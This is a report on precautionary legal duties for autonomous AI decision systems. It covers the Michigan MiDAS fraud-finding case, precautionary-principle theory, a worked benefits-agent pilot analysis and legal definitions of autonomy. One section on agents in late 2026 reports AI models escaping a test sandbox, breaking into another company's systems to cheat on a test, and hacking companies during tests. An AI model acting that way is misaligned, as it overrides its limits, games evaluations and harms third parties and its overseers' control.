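# Precautionary legal duties for AI systems that decide without human intervention

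## What these duties are and what they are meant to prevent

A precautionary duty is a legal duty to act against a possible harm before there is proof that it will occur. For example, a drug company must test a medicine before selling it, even if no one suspects it is dangerous. Lawmakers have begun to place similar duties on those who build or use AI systems that make decisions about people. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act. The duties are usually to assess the risk before use, keep a person able to step in while the system runs, and review the results afterwards.

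These duties matter most for autonomous systems, meaning systems whose decisions take effect before anyone with the power to change them has examined them. An official who decides a claim by hand has to read the file and may notice that it makes no sense. An autonomous system skips this step and repeats any mistake in its rules in every case that fits them. The duties are meant to restore some of the protection that the reading gave while keeping some of the speed.

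### In, on and out of the loop

People who write about supervising machines usually describe the human as in, on or out of "the loop". An influential set of definitions comes from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It described a human-in-the-loop weapon as one that delivers force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires by itself, but an operator can override it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon does both without any human input. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) extends the terms to any automated process, according to whether a human is directly involved, oversees the process or is absent.

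In a welfare office that uses software to suspend payments, an officer in the loop approves each suspension before the payment stops. An officer on the loop watches suspensions as the software carries them out and can cancel any of them. If the officer is out of the loop, the first person to look at the case is probably the claimant, when they notice that the rent money has not arrived.

Definitions differ on whether a system with someone on the loop counts as autonomous. Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that the US military's term "autonomous weapon system" also included weapons under human supervision, which Human Rights Watch classified separately. The working definition above includes them too, since an officer watching a list has not examined the decision before it takes effect.

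The image shows where a person is placed but not what the person can do there. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns in a checklist (EDPS (2026)) that the effectiveness of human oversight depends heavily on its design and practice. An officer can easily have one of three powers and lack the others. Intervention means changing or blocking a particular decision before or while it takes effect. Control is the standing power to limit, pause or shut down the whole system. Review means examining a single case or the system's record after a decision.

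### Fixed decisions and AI agents

Some automated decisions follow rules that a programmer wrote in advance, such as refusing a claim if the form is late. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as sending messages, moving money or changing records, which it chooses as it goes along. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on keeping prediction, recommendation, decision and execution separate. A program that only predicts fraud has not yet affected anyone. One that also recommends a suspension, decides on it and stops the payment has passed three points at which a person could have objected. An agent may go through all four stages and then take further actions, such as writing to an employer and amending the file based on the reply.

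A regulator can check a system that follows fixed rules by reading the rules. Erica Stanford of the law firm CMS notes in a chapter of Kerrigan's *AI, Machine Learning & Big Data* (2025) that systems which learn from data may not explain their outputs and do not always return the same output for the same request. Regulators therefore learn much less from reading the code of these systems and have to rely more on testing.

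### Before the harm or after it, and on whom

These duties can fall on the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service, and on the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. For example, a software firm that sells an AI system for processing benefit claims is a provider, and a city that uses it to run its benefits office is a deployer.

A precautionary duty binds these organisations whether or not anyone has been harmed, and a regulator can enforce it against a system that has not yet failed. Under liability, someone who has suffered a loss sues, and a court orders compensation. Liability has the advantages that it costs nothing where no harm occurs, does not require officials to predict anything, and encourages care through the threat of being sued. Its difficulties with AI are mostly about proof. Stanford's chapter in Kerrigan describes developers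 who can plead that a defect was unknowable at the time of release, and "responsibility gaps" in which the developer, the supplier of the data and the executive each blame another. Stanford lists certification before sale, modelled on aircraft testing, as one remedy, and this is the strictest form of precautionary duty.

How much this timing matters is easier to judge from a case that ran its full course.

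### MiDAS, 2013 to 2015

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. The state was short of money after the 2008 recession, and its auditor had found that the agency may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency also hoped to save on wages by cutting more than 400 workers, about a third of its staff, according to Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*.

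The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described what MiDAS did by itself in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020). The system compared employers' wage records with claimants' claims and sent the claimant a questionnaire when it found a discrepancy. If the claimant failed to answer within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, MiDAS by default found intentional fraud. It made the same finding against anyone who chose certain multiple-choice answers, even a claimant who indicated that there was no intent to give false information. MiDAS could not assess intent. It made its findings usually at night, issued the notices, and demanded repayment with a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, tax refunds were seized, and then wages. MiDAS, which the court called "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence",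 did all this using fixed "logic trees".

Grant Bauserman, the named plaintiff in the main lawsuit, drew benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency told him in December 2014 that he owed $19,910, including penalties and interest. He protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. It did not declare its findings "null and void" and return the money until September 2015. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, lists worse consequences for others, including foreclosures, repossessed vehicles and bankruptcies.

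The figure most often quoted for the system's error rate is 93%. It comes from a first review of only some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. The fuller count is in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The fraud allegations of the period involved 49,910 people, some with more than one case, and the agency re-examined the 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed:

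| How the agency first decided the case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Begun by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The agency reported that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. This is the agency's account of its own mistakes, though it fits the design the court described. MiDAS could detect that two records disagreed, but it could not tell whether someone had lied or made an honest mistake, and the penalty depended on that distinction.

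For a drafter, the 44% is the more troubling number. The table doesn't prove that adding a person halves the error, because the cases that reached investigators may have differed from the rest. The investigators' findings also still failed at a rate no office would knowingly accept. Part of the explanation is that staff applied the same logic trees as the software, and a person who applies a bad rule conscientiously still gets a bad result. Wage averaging was another part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's progress report on the staffed cases, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), states that in 72% of the reversals up to that point, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter, which made it look as if the person had worked in weeks when he or she had not.

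Responsibility for MiDAS was divided among several parties, and any law on the subject has to account for such divisions. FAST Enterprises, a software company, configured and coded the system, so it would now be called the provider. The agency was the deployer, but it also wrote the logic trees. A consultancy, CSG Government Solutions, recommended spreading wages over time where better information was missing. It also recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions for an examiner to approve, and that an examiner who disagreed should need a manager's approval. The agency instead automated the whole process.

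The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency switched off its automatic fraud findings in August 2015. *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) announced an agreement in a federal lawsuit that bound the agency to its new practice of having trained staff review every potential fraud case. Michigan later passed a law against fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. The 2017 reviews also led to refunds of more than $20.8 million.

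Damages took much longer. The state argued that claimants could not sue it for money over a breach of their constitutional right to due process, and the Michigan Supreme Court did not reject that argument until July 2022, by four votes to three. The case then settled for $20 million. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) records final approval of the settlement on 29 January 2024, more than ten years after the launch. An earlier ruling had limited the class to people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reported that this left 8,205 eligible people, of whom 3,206 filed claims. Those who filed were to receive an average of about $3,060, and 969 of them were also to receive a hardship award averaging $4,131.

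The separate federal case against individual officials and contractors yielded little. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, published by FindLaw, the appeals court held two agency supervisors immune because the remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money, and because no precedent had clearly made that procedure unlawful. Four claimants then settled with the contractors for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*.

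Liability therefore worked, but only for a minority and after a decade. Whether a duty imposed beforehand would have done better depends on the duty. If the agency had been obliged to run MiDAS on a few hundred old cases and compare the findings with careful decisions made by hand, it would very likely have discovered that silence is poor evidence of intent. A duty that only required an employee to sign each finding might have changed much less, given what happened in the cases that had an investigator.

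### What agents do unsupervised in late 2026

AI agents now write and run software, operate websites and work through long tasks without a person approving each step, and they sometimes act in ways their developers did not expect. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models exploited a software flaw to leave a closed test environment, reached the internet and entered the internal systems of the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on a test. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own agents had hacked companies during tests, and in October Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites. Incidents in testing are a poor guide to error rates in a benefits office. But these models broke into another company without any rule telling them to, whereas the Michigan system followed logic trees that people had written in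 full.

### The benefit agent

To illustrate the drafting choices, suppose a city buys an AI agent from a software company to run its benefits office's casework. The agent reads claims, requests records, writes to claimants, decides cases and suspends payments, all without an officer seeing the case first.

The agent makes 20,000 decisions a month, or 1,000 each working day. Of the 20,000, 1,000 are suspensions, and 4% of those are wrong. That is 40 households a month, or two each working day. The average payment is €700 a month, so if every wrongful suspension lasts one month, those households together go without €28,000.

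This example deliberately uses an agent far more accurate than MiDAS, because almost any rule would prohibit a system that is wrong 85% of the time. A system that gets 96 out of 100 suspensions right is a harder case. The city can fairly argue that its officers might do no better, but 40 families a month still wrongly lose the money they live on, and nobody knows in advance which families they will be.

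Someone drafting a law to cover it has to answer these questions, more or less in this order:

1. How much precaution should the law demand, given that delay and checking also cost claimants something?
2. Which systems count as autonomous, and does an officer watching a screen take the agent outside the law?
3. Is a month without €700 a significant harm, and do 40 such losses count separately or together?
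4. What must the city and the company find out before the agent handles its first claim, and who judges whether their assessment is good enough?
5. Who must be able to block a suspension or stop the agent altogether, and how quickly?
6. How can anyone tell whether that person would in fact catch a wrong suspension?
7. What must someone examine afterwards, in the single case and across the agent's whole record?
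8. Which duties fall on the company and which on the city, and what happens to either if it ignores them?

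## Choosing how much precaution the law should demand

Anyone drafting a law for the city's benefit agent has to decide early how to treat harms that nobody can prove or rule out. A hidden fault could cause such a harm. For example, the agent might misread the payslips of one large employer and cut off benefits to everyone who works there, and the tests might have included no such payslips. The 40 wrongful suspensions a month are different, because the city can count them and argue about whether they are acceptable. Lawyers and philosophers have discussed uncertain harms for decades under the name of the precautionary principle, mostly in relation to pollution, food and chemicals.

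### The parts of a precautionary principle

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes more than a dozen versions of the precautionary principle, which is usually summarized as "better safe than sorry". Most versions share four parts, which the philosopher Per Sandin identified in 1999: a threat, uncertainty about the threat, an action in response, and a command that sets how binding the action is.

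A drafter can adjust each part separately. For the benefit agent, the threat could be any wrongful suspension or only one that leads to an eviction. The evidence needed could be a plausible story or a pattern in test results, and the action could be anything from a warning to a ban. Two texts often quoted as models, Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration and the Wingspread statement, differ on all four parts. Governments adopted Principle 15 at a United Nations conference in 1992, and about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote the Wingspread statement in 1998.

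| Part | Rio Principle 15 | Wingspread statement |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Harm to human health or the environment |
| Uncertainty | Lack of full scientific certainty | Some causes and effects not fully established |
| Action | Cost-effective measures | Precautionary measures, after looking at all alternatives, including doing nothing |
| Command | Uncertainty is no reason for postponing the measures | Measures should be taken, and the proponent of the activity bears the burden of proof |

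Under the Rio wording, an official may not refuse to act merely because the proof is incomplete. The official may still refuse for other reasons, such as cost, so many writers call this a weak version. In Michigan, a consultancy had advised that an examiner should approve each fraud finding. A weak rule would have stopped the agency from rejecting that advice on the ground that nobody had yet proved any harm. But the agency wanted to save wages, so it would probably have given that as its reason and rejected the advice anyway.

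The Wingspread version is stronger mainly because it reverses the burden of proof. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders usually mean that a company must prove safety up to a set standard, not absolutely, as critics sometimes assume. The dispute is therefore about where to set the standard. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri points out that a company has a reason to investigate its product if it must show the product is safe, but may prefer not to look if the product counts as safe until someone else proves otherwise. This matters a great deal for AI agents because the provider and deployer hold the test results and logs, while a claimant has only a letter. Arcuri proposes sharing the burden. Whoever wants regulation would produce some evidence of serious harm, and the company would then have to supply specified information.

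Sandin (2004) adds that a precaution is always a precaution against something, and that people should say what. A statute that orders only "appropriate precautions" does not specify which harm to prevent, and a precaution against one harm may do nothing about another. For example, an officer who watches for mistaken suspensions does not prevent a leak of claimants' medical records.

### How European law made the principle usable

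The EU's treaties base environmental policy on the precautionary principle without defining it. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) gives guidelines for using it. Officials may invoke the principle only after they have identified a potentially dangerous effect, and scientists have evaluated it as fully as they can but still find the risk too uncertain. Deciding what level of risk is acceptable is then, in the Commission's words, "an eminently political responsibility", and the right decision may be to do nothing.

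If the authorities act, the guidelines require their measures to be proportionate to the chosen level of protection and consistent with measures already taken in similar areas. The authorities must also compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting. This comparison includes non-financial considerations, such as whether the public would accept the measure, and health takes precedence over economic considerations. The Commission accepts that a total ban is not always proportionate but is sometimes the only possible response.

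Precautionary measures are also provisional. Discussing the world trade rules on food safety, the Commission stressed that "provisional" refers to the state of scientific knowledge and not to a time limit. A drafter could easily miss this and restrict the benefit agent for 12 months, after which the restriction would end automatically even if nobody had learned anything.

The guidelines are more cautious than the Wingspread statement about shifting the burden of proof to producers. Makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives already need approval before they sell their products. For most other products, consumers have to demonstrate the danger, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*. Authorities may shift the burden to the producer case by case, but not for all products. A law that made every AI provider prove safety would therefore go well beyond the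 guidelines. The guidelines also concern the environment and the health of people, animals and plants. A missed benefit payment can damage someone's health, but only indirectly, so a drafter who wants precaution in a benefits office has to write out the duty rather than just invoke the principle.

A case about shellfish shows how strict precaution works in practice. In 1999 and 2000 the Dutch government licensed a cooperative to fish for cockles mechanically in the Waddenzee, a coastal sea legally protected as a bird area. Two conservation groups objected that the fishing damaged the seabed and took food from oystercatchers and eider ducks. Most studies did not clearly show significant harm, so the groups would have struggled if they had needed to prove it.

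The Dutch court asked the EU's highest court how to apply the Habitats Directive, the EU's main law on protected natural sites. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of 7. 9. 2004 — Case C-127/02* (2004) set out a procedure with three steps:

1. **Screening.** The authority asks whether the project is likely to have a significant effect on the site, alone or together with other projects. The judges set a low bar here: an assessment must follow unless objective information rules such an effect out.
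2. **Assessment.** The authority identifies every aspect of the project that could affect the site's conservation objectives, using the best scientific knowledge in the field.
3. **Permission.** The authority may approve the project only if it has made certain that the site's integrity will not suffer. According to the summary on InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, that is so only where "no reasonable scientific doubt remains". Where doubt does remain, as InforMEA notes in its abstract of the case, the authority has to refuse.

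The Directive allows a project that fails the assessment to go ahead for "imperative reasons of overriding public interest" if there is no alternative and the state compensates for the damage to the network of protected sites. The European Court of Justice held that cockle fishing counted as a new project each time its annual licence came up for renewal, even though the fishing had gone on for years. By analogy, a city might have to repeat the three steps when it renews the agent's contract or installs a major update.

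The analogy is limited because a benefits office has no equivalent of a bird reserve's written conservation objectives, or of biologists' broad agreement on how to count birds, until the legislature supplies one. The "no reasonable doubt" standard is also very hard to meet for a system whose answers can vary. Applying it to the full use of an AI agent would probably amount to a ban for now, whatever the legislature intended. Renn and Stirling, who designed a general precautionary procedure for the EU, put more weight on sorting threats. Their procedure screens for both seriousness and uncertainty, and only threats with real scientific uncertainty go on to a special precautionary appraisal. A legislature that expects thousands of AI systems a year would need something similar.

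### Why "risk-based" does not mean precautionary

Lawmakers usually describe their AI laws as risk-based, meaning that the demands grow with the likelihood and severity of harm. Kaminski argues in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that risk regulation tends to differ from precaution, although the two sound similar. Many scholars understand risk regulation as measuring harms, reducing them and accepting what is left in return for the benefits. Its supporters mainly want to avoid laws that are too strict, while supporters of precaution mainly want to avoid laws that are too lax.

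Kaminski's central point is that risk regulation typically rests on the assumption that people will use the technology, so the work consists of making it fit to use. The city's staff might fill in a long form about how to lower the agent's error rate without ever asking whether software should stop anyone's subsistence income at all.

Kaminski describes further problems with risk regulation as its "policy baggage." Risk regulation works best for harms that can be counted. In the city's case, the assessment would include the €28,000 a month in wrongly withheld payments but probably not the humiliation of a false accusation. Risk analysis also adds up effects across whole populations, so a large benefit to many people can outweigh a severe harm to a few. It can also make a political choice look technical. Whether a 4% error rate is good enough depends on what a city owes its poorest residents,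 which statisticians have no special authority to decide.

Kaminski still does not reject risk regulation, which can overlap with precaution. American regulators, for example, keep new drugs and nuclear reactors out of use until they are satisfied about safety. Kaminski criticises AI laws for making little use of tools that fall between the two, such as conditional licences and thresholds at which an operator must shut a system down.

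*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, criticises the same laws from the other side. It treats the EU's AI Act as a product of the precautionary principle. Both descriptions fit parts of the Act, which bans a few uses outright but allows high-risk systems onto the market once they meet its requirements. The label matters less than the default the drafter chooses, which determines whether the city may switch the agent on unless someone objects or must keep it off until someone is satisfied.

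The most recent official advice in Europe combines the two approaches. On 16 November 2026 the European Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors and its ethics advisory group published a joint statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism). The Commission called such a joint statement unusual, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). The advisers argue that traditional guard rails are no longer enough and that the pace of deployment should depend on the danger. They would let lower-risk applications move faster but want tougher tests, closer human supervision and better safeguards for "high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse deployments".

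Read literally, the "or" in that phrase means that high autonomy would justify stricter treatment even where the estimated risk is low. A good argument for this is that the estimate may be wrong. An autonomous system can do a lot of damage before anyone notices, and if the harm is hard to reverse, correcting the estimate afterwards comes too late. The benefit agent is highly autonomous, and its mistakes are only partly reversible, because the city can repay €700 but cannot easily undo an eviction.

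The advisers also call safety and security "absolute prerequisites" and, in the same abstract, recommend a proportionate, risk-based approach. The two positions are consistent only if someone decides which harms can never be traded off. Because the statement is non-binding advice, the legislature still has to make that decision.

### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

The best-known objection comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who in 2005 considered a strong principle that requires regulation whenever there is a possible danger to people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Every course of action, including regulation, carries some such risk, so the principle forbids both regulating and not regulating.

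Suppose the law prohibited the benefits office from handling claims in any way that might leave a family without income. The office couldn't use the agent, because a hidden fault might cause that. But the law would also forbid working without the agent, since the office might then take six more weeks over each claim, and some families would run out of money while they waited.

Defenders reply that Sunstein attacked a version of the precautionary principle that almost nobody holds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most formulations apply only to severe dangers, and studies of past regulation suggest that the harms of acting and not acting are usually far from equal. This reply works well for asbestos but less well for welfare payments, where a slow decision and a wrong decision can hurt the same people in the same way. A law on AI agents that decide benefits should at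 least require the city to compare the harm from delays with the harm from errors.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offers a narrower rule. He starts from maximin, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin can be absurdly timid. If one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5, it selects the first option, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, therefore limits it to cases that meet four conditions:

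- nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence
- the decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes
- the threats are realistic

The benefit agent probably meets three of Gardiner's conditions. Estimates of hidden faults are poor, MiDAS shows that the threat is realistic, and most people would find mass wrongful suspensions unacceptable. But a city that is short of money cares about the savings, so Gardiner's conditions don't require it to follow maximin. The legislature could change this by deciding that administrative savings may never count against subsistence income. That would be a defensible moral position rather than a claim that the facts are uncertain.

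The philosopher Daniel Steel addresses the paralysis more directly. For Steel, a usable principle names a harm, a level of knowledge and a precaution, and adjusts them to one another. The adjustment must pass two tests. *Consistency* requires that a version of the principle not recommend a precaution it would also forbid. *Efficiency* requires the authority to choose the least costly of the precautions that remain. In the example of the six-week delay, a ban on the agent fails the consistency test because it also leaves families without income. The city would have to look for another precaution, such as more staff or a limited launch.

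Sunstein's second objection is that weak versions are trivial, since everyone already agrees that action does not require absolute proof. Steel answers that a weak version still rules out some methods of deciding. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis multiplies each harm by its probability. If nobody can supply the probability, the analyst may leave the harm out, which even the Rio wording would forbid the city to do. Regulators also waited for proof that asbestos was harmful, which suggests that not everyone agrees with the principle Sunstein considers trivial.

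### What precaution costs innovation

According to AEI, critics commonly complain that the precautionary principle can distort regulatory priorities, justify protectionism and stifle innovation. AEI proposes regulating specific applications case by case, because it considers general risk frameworks a poor fit for systems such as ChatGPT. A statute covering only benefit decisions would partly meet this objection to general frameworks, but it would not cover an AI agent in a hospital.

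Delay causes losses even where no inventor is involved. If the agent would save €1 million a year, each month of delay costs the city about €83,000. If the agent is also more accurate than tired officers, delay harms the claimants whose cases it would have got right. These losses are easy to overlook because people rarely complain publicly that a machine would have avoided an officer's mistake.

A legislature that accepts more risk for the sake of innovation still has to decide who pays for the harm. In *Non-contractual liability applicable to artificial intelligence*, Antunes (2023) examines how EU law weighs an "innovation principle" against the precautionary principle and allows for acceptable residual risks, those that remain after safeguards are in place. Antunes concludes that the EU needs compensation funds for people injured by high-risk AI systems. This seems fair, because if the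 whole city gains from the agent, the 40 families a month should not bear the losses alone.

### The benefit agent under three rules

Suppose the agent saves the city €1 million a year, a hidden fault would cost €10 million, and experts put the probability of such a fault in the first year anywhere from 2% to 30%. The expected cost of a fault is then between €0.2 million and €3 million. After counting the savings, the expected result of a launch ranges from a net gain of €0.8 million to a net loss of €2 million, with the city breaking even at a probability of 10%. Using the midpoint of 16% to decide whether to launch would assume more precision than the experts have.

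Kolt, a legal scholar who writes about rare AI disasters, proposes that cost-benefit analysis of AI rules should give more weight to the worst outcomes. If the city gave the €10 million double weight, the break-even point would fall to 5%, which is still between 2% and 30%. The extra weight would therefore make the city more careful, but it wouldn't be enough to decide what the city should do.

Now add a third option, a pilot in which the agent handles one claim in ten for a year. If the damage from a fault grows with the number of claims, the first-year results are as follows:

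| Option | No hidden fault | Hidden fault |
|---|---|---|
| Full launch | gain of €1 million | loss of €9 million |
| No launch | 0 | 0 |
| Pilot on a tenth of claims | gain of €0.1 million | loss of €0.9 million |

Under a **strong rule** like the one in the Waddenzee case, the city may not launch, because even a 2% chance of a €10 million fault probably leaves reasonable doubt. Maximin gives the same result. The city gives up €1 million a year and learns nothing about how the agent behaves in use, so the doubt may never go away.

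Under a **weak rule**, the city must not ignore the fault merely because nobody has proved it. But it could comply by setting up a telephone line for complaints and still launch the agent for everyone. It would then be exposed to the full €9 million loss.

The **capped pilot** limits the loss to €0.9 million. It also does best under minimax regret, a rule that picks the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best result the city could have had in the same situation. The worst shortfall is €9 million for a full launch, €1 million for no launch and €0.9 million for the pilot. With these figures, one tenth is the best share of claims to give the agent under this rule. If the agent handles a share *s*, the shortfall in millions of euros is 1 − *s* without a fault and 9*s* with one. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at *s* = 0.1.

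But most of the pilot's value comes from what the city learns. Assume that the pilot would reveal a hidden fault 80% of the time. On the pessimistic estimate, 30 of every 100 such agents have a fault. The pilot catches 24 of them, and the other 6 pass with the 70 sound agents, so an agent that passes has a 6 in 76 chance of a fault, or about 8%. On the optimistic estimate, the chance falls to about 0.4%. Both figures are below the break-even point of 10%, so the pessimists and the optimists can agree to launch an agent that passes.

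To achieve this, a pilot has to catch roughly three in four faults on these numbers. If it caught only half, the pessimistic figure after a clean result would still be about 18%. A law that merely orders "a pilot" therefore omits the most important requirement, that the pilot be able to find the fault. For example, a three-month trial in spring would miss an error that appears only when benefit rates change in January. A cap on claims also gives no protection if the agent can delete the records of people outside the pilot, so the city has to limit the agent's access as well.

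The pilot also costs the city €0.9 million in forgone savings in its first year, nearly as much as not launching at all, and the city must pay officers to recheck the agent's work. It costs less than a ban only because it can end. The economist Alan Randall's version of the precautionary principle supports this expense. Under his version, a good remedy should both protect people and produce evidence, and the more evidence it is likely to produce, the less proof of danger an authority should need before ordering it.

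For an agent like this one, a capped pilot seems the best default. The strong rule makes more sense where even a small trial could do irreversible harm, and the weak rule where the worst outcome is a nuisance. A clause that adopts the pilot could read:

> A deployer shall not put an autonomous AI system into full use while there is a credible possibility of significant harm that testing has not ruled out, unless a trial that limits the harm and is likely to reveal its cause has produced no sign of it. Lack of proof that the harm will occur does not excuse the deployer from this duty. [Alternative: A deployer shall not use an autonomous AI system until the deployer has shown that no reasonable doubt remains about the absence of significant harm.]

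## Defining "autonomous"

The clause on pilots applies only to an "autonomous AI system". The city could therefore avoid the pilot by showing that its benefit agent is not autonomous, perhaps by hiring an officer to press "approve" on each decision. Under the working definition, this would not be enough, because the officer could press the button without examining the decision. Existing laws use other tests, and under some of them the officer's approval would be enough to exempt the city.

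### Definitions that describe the machine

The European Parliament tried twice to define autonomy. A 2017 resolution on robots described it as the ability to take decisions and carry them out "independently of external control or influence". Read literally, this excludes almost every system, because someone always builds it, sets its goal and gives it data. The resolution also suggested a special legal status for robots. Kim recounts in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency* (2023) that the Parliament dropped this idea in 2020 because harm involving AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system.

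The 2020 resolution, on liability, defined an autonomous system more practically, as one that works with "a set of pre-determined instructions, without being limited to such instructions". This covers the benefit agent, which chooses its own steps towards a goal. Nobody checked MiDAS's automatic fraud findings before the letters went out, but the definition leaves MiDAS out because it never departed from its logic trees.

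The EU's AI Act requires much less autonomy. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), only a system that people operate entirely by hand has too little autonomy to qualify. A program that takes typed input and produces a recommendation already has "some degree of independence of action", because nobody specified that exact recommendation. Both the benefit agent and a spam filter therefore meet the autonomy requirement.

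The AI Act can use a broad notion of autonomy because it relies on the concept only to help distinguish AI from other software. Its heavier duties depend on what the system is for. Copying the Act's wording into a law aimed at unsupervised systems would extend that law to nearly all AI.

The requirement that the system infer causes the opposite problem, because it excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The MiDAS logic trees fit that description closely, so MiDAS would probably fall outside the Act. A lawyer could argue otherwise, since the European Commission counts some expert systems (programs that reason from knowledge encoded by specialists) as AI. Whether the software had learned its rules or a committee had written them made no difference to the people wrongly accused of fraud, so a law on benefit decisions should cover both kinds of software.

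The British government's 2023 white paper on AI describes autonomous systems as ones that can "make decisions without the express intent or ongoing control of a human" (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026). This description does mention a human, but it doesn't specify what the human has to do to be in control.

### Definitions that depend on what a person did

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If "solely" is read literally, the rule is easy to avoid, because a single human click makes the process partly manual.

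The leading case is the CJEU's *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely consumers are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only informed lenders, who made the decisions themselves.

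If SCHUFA had been right that only the lender made a decision, OQ would have had nobody to ask about the score, because the lender could not explain it and SCHUFA, which knew how it was produced, would have decided nothing. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judges' worry about "a risk of circumventing Article 22" if the score counted only as preparation.

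The CJEU therefore held that producing the score is itself a decision when the score plays "a determining role" in whether someone gets credit. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". It also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. A city in the EU that wanted its agent to suspend payments without human intervention would in practice need a law authorising this, with safeguards such as the right to have a person intervene.

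The judgment makes it harder to use a signature as proof that a person made the decision. If the agent's proposal settles the matter, the proposal can count as the decision, whoever signs it afterwards. But the reasoning depends heavily on the facts of the case. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, it was far from obvious that a score is a decision, and the judges relied on the German court's description of lenders drawing "strongly" on it. They did not say how strongly a lender must draw on a score for it to count as a decision.

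It is also hard to measure reliance by how often people agree with the machine when the machine is usually right. The benefit agent gets 96% of its suspensions right, so an officer who read every file and made no mistakes would agree with it 96% of the time, which most people would call "almost all cases". An officer who approved every suspension without reading the file would agree 100% of the time. A rule based only on agreement would barely distinguish between these officers, and it would work less well as the agent became more accurate.

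Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone from personal data, according to *Rethinking creative fairness under the UK's new automated decision-making rules*. Most of the Act's main data protection provisions were in force by February 2026, according to a Northern Ireland business advice service's guide, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*.

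An officer who approves a decision without looking at it does not provide "meaningful" involvement. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's local government innovation office and the law firm Shoosmiths, advises that human review should be timely, competent and more than "a token gesture". The statute leaves much of this open. Article 22D, in the Act's *Part 5 Data protection and privacy*, lets the Secretary of State issue regulations describing cases in which there is or is not meaningful involvement. One minister could use this power to rule out three-second approvals, and a later one could use it to accept them to save money.

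The EU and UK tests also have different consequences. The EU forbids solely automated decisions unless an exception applies. LOTI notes that the 2025 Act relaxes this restriction in the UK, where a city can often automate the decision if it provides safeguards. An EU city therefore has more to gain than a UK city from adding a person who has no real influence on the decision.

California's privacy regulations, whose rules on automated decisions businesses must follow from January 2027, contain the clearest checklist. They cover technology used to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making. A business substantially replaces it by using the output to make a decision without human involvement, and involvement counts only if the person:

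- knows how to interpret and use the output
- reviews and analyses the output together with any other information relevant to the decision
- has the authority to change the decision

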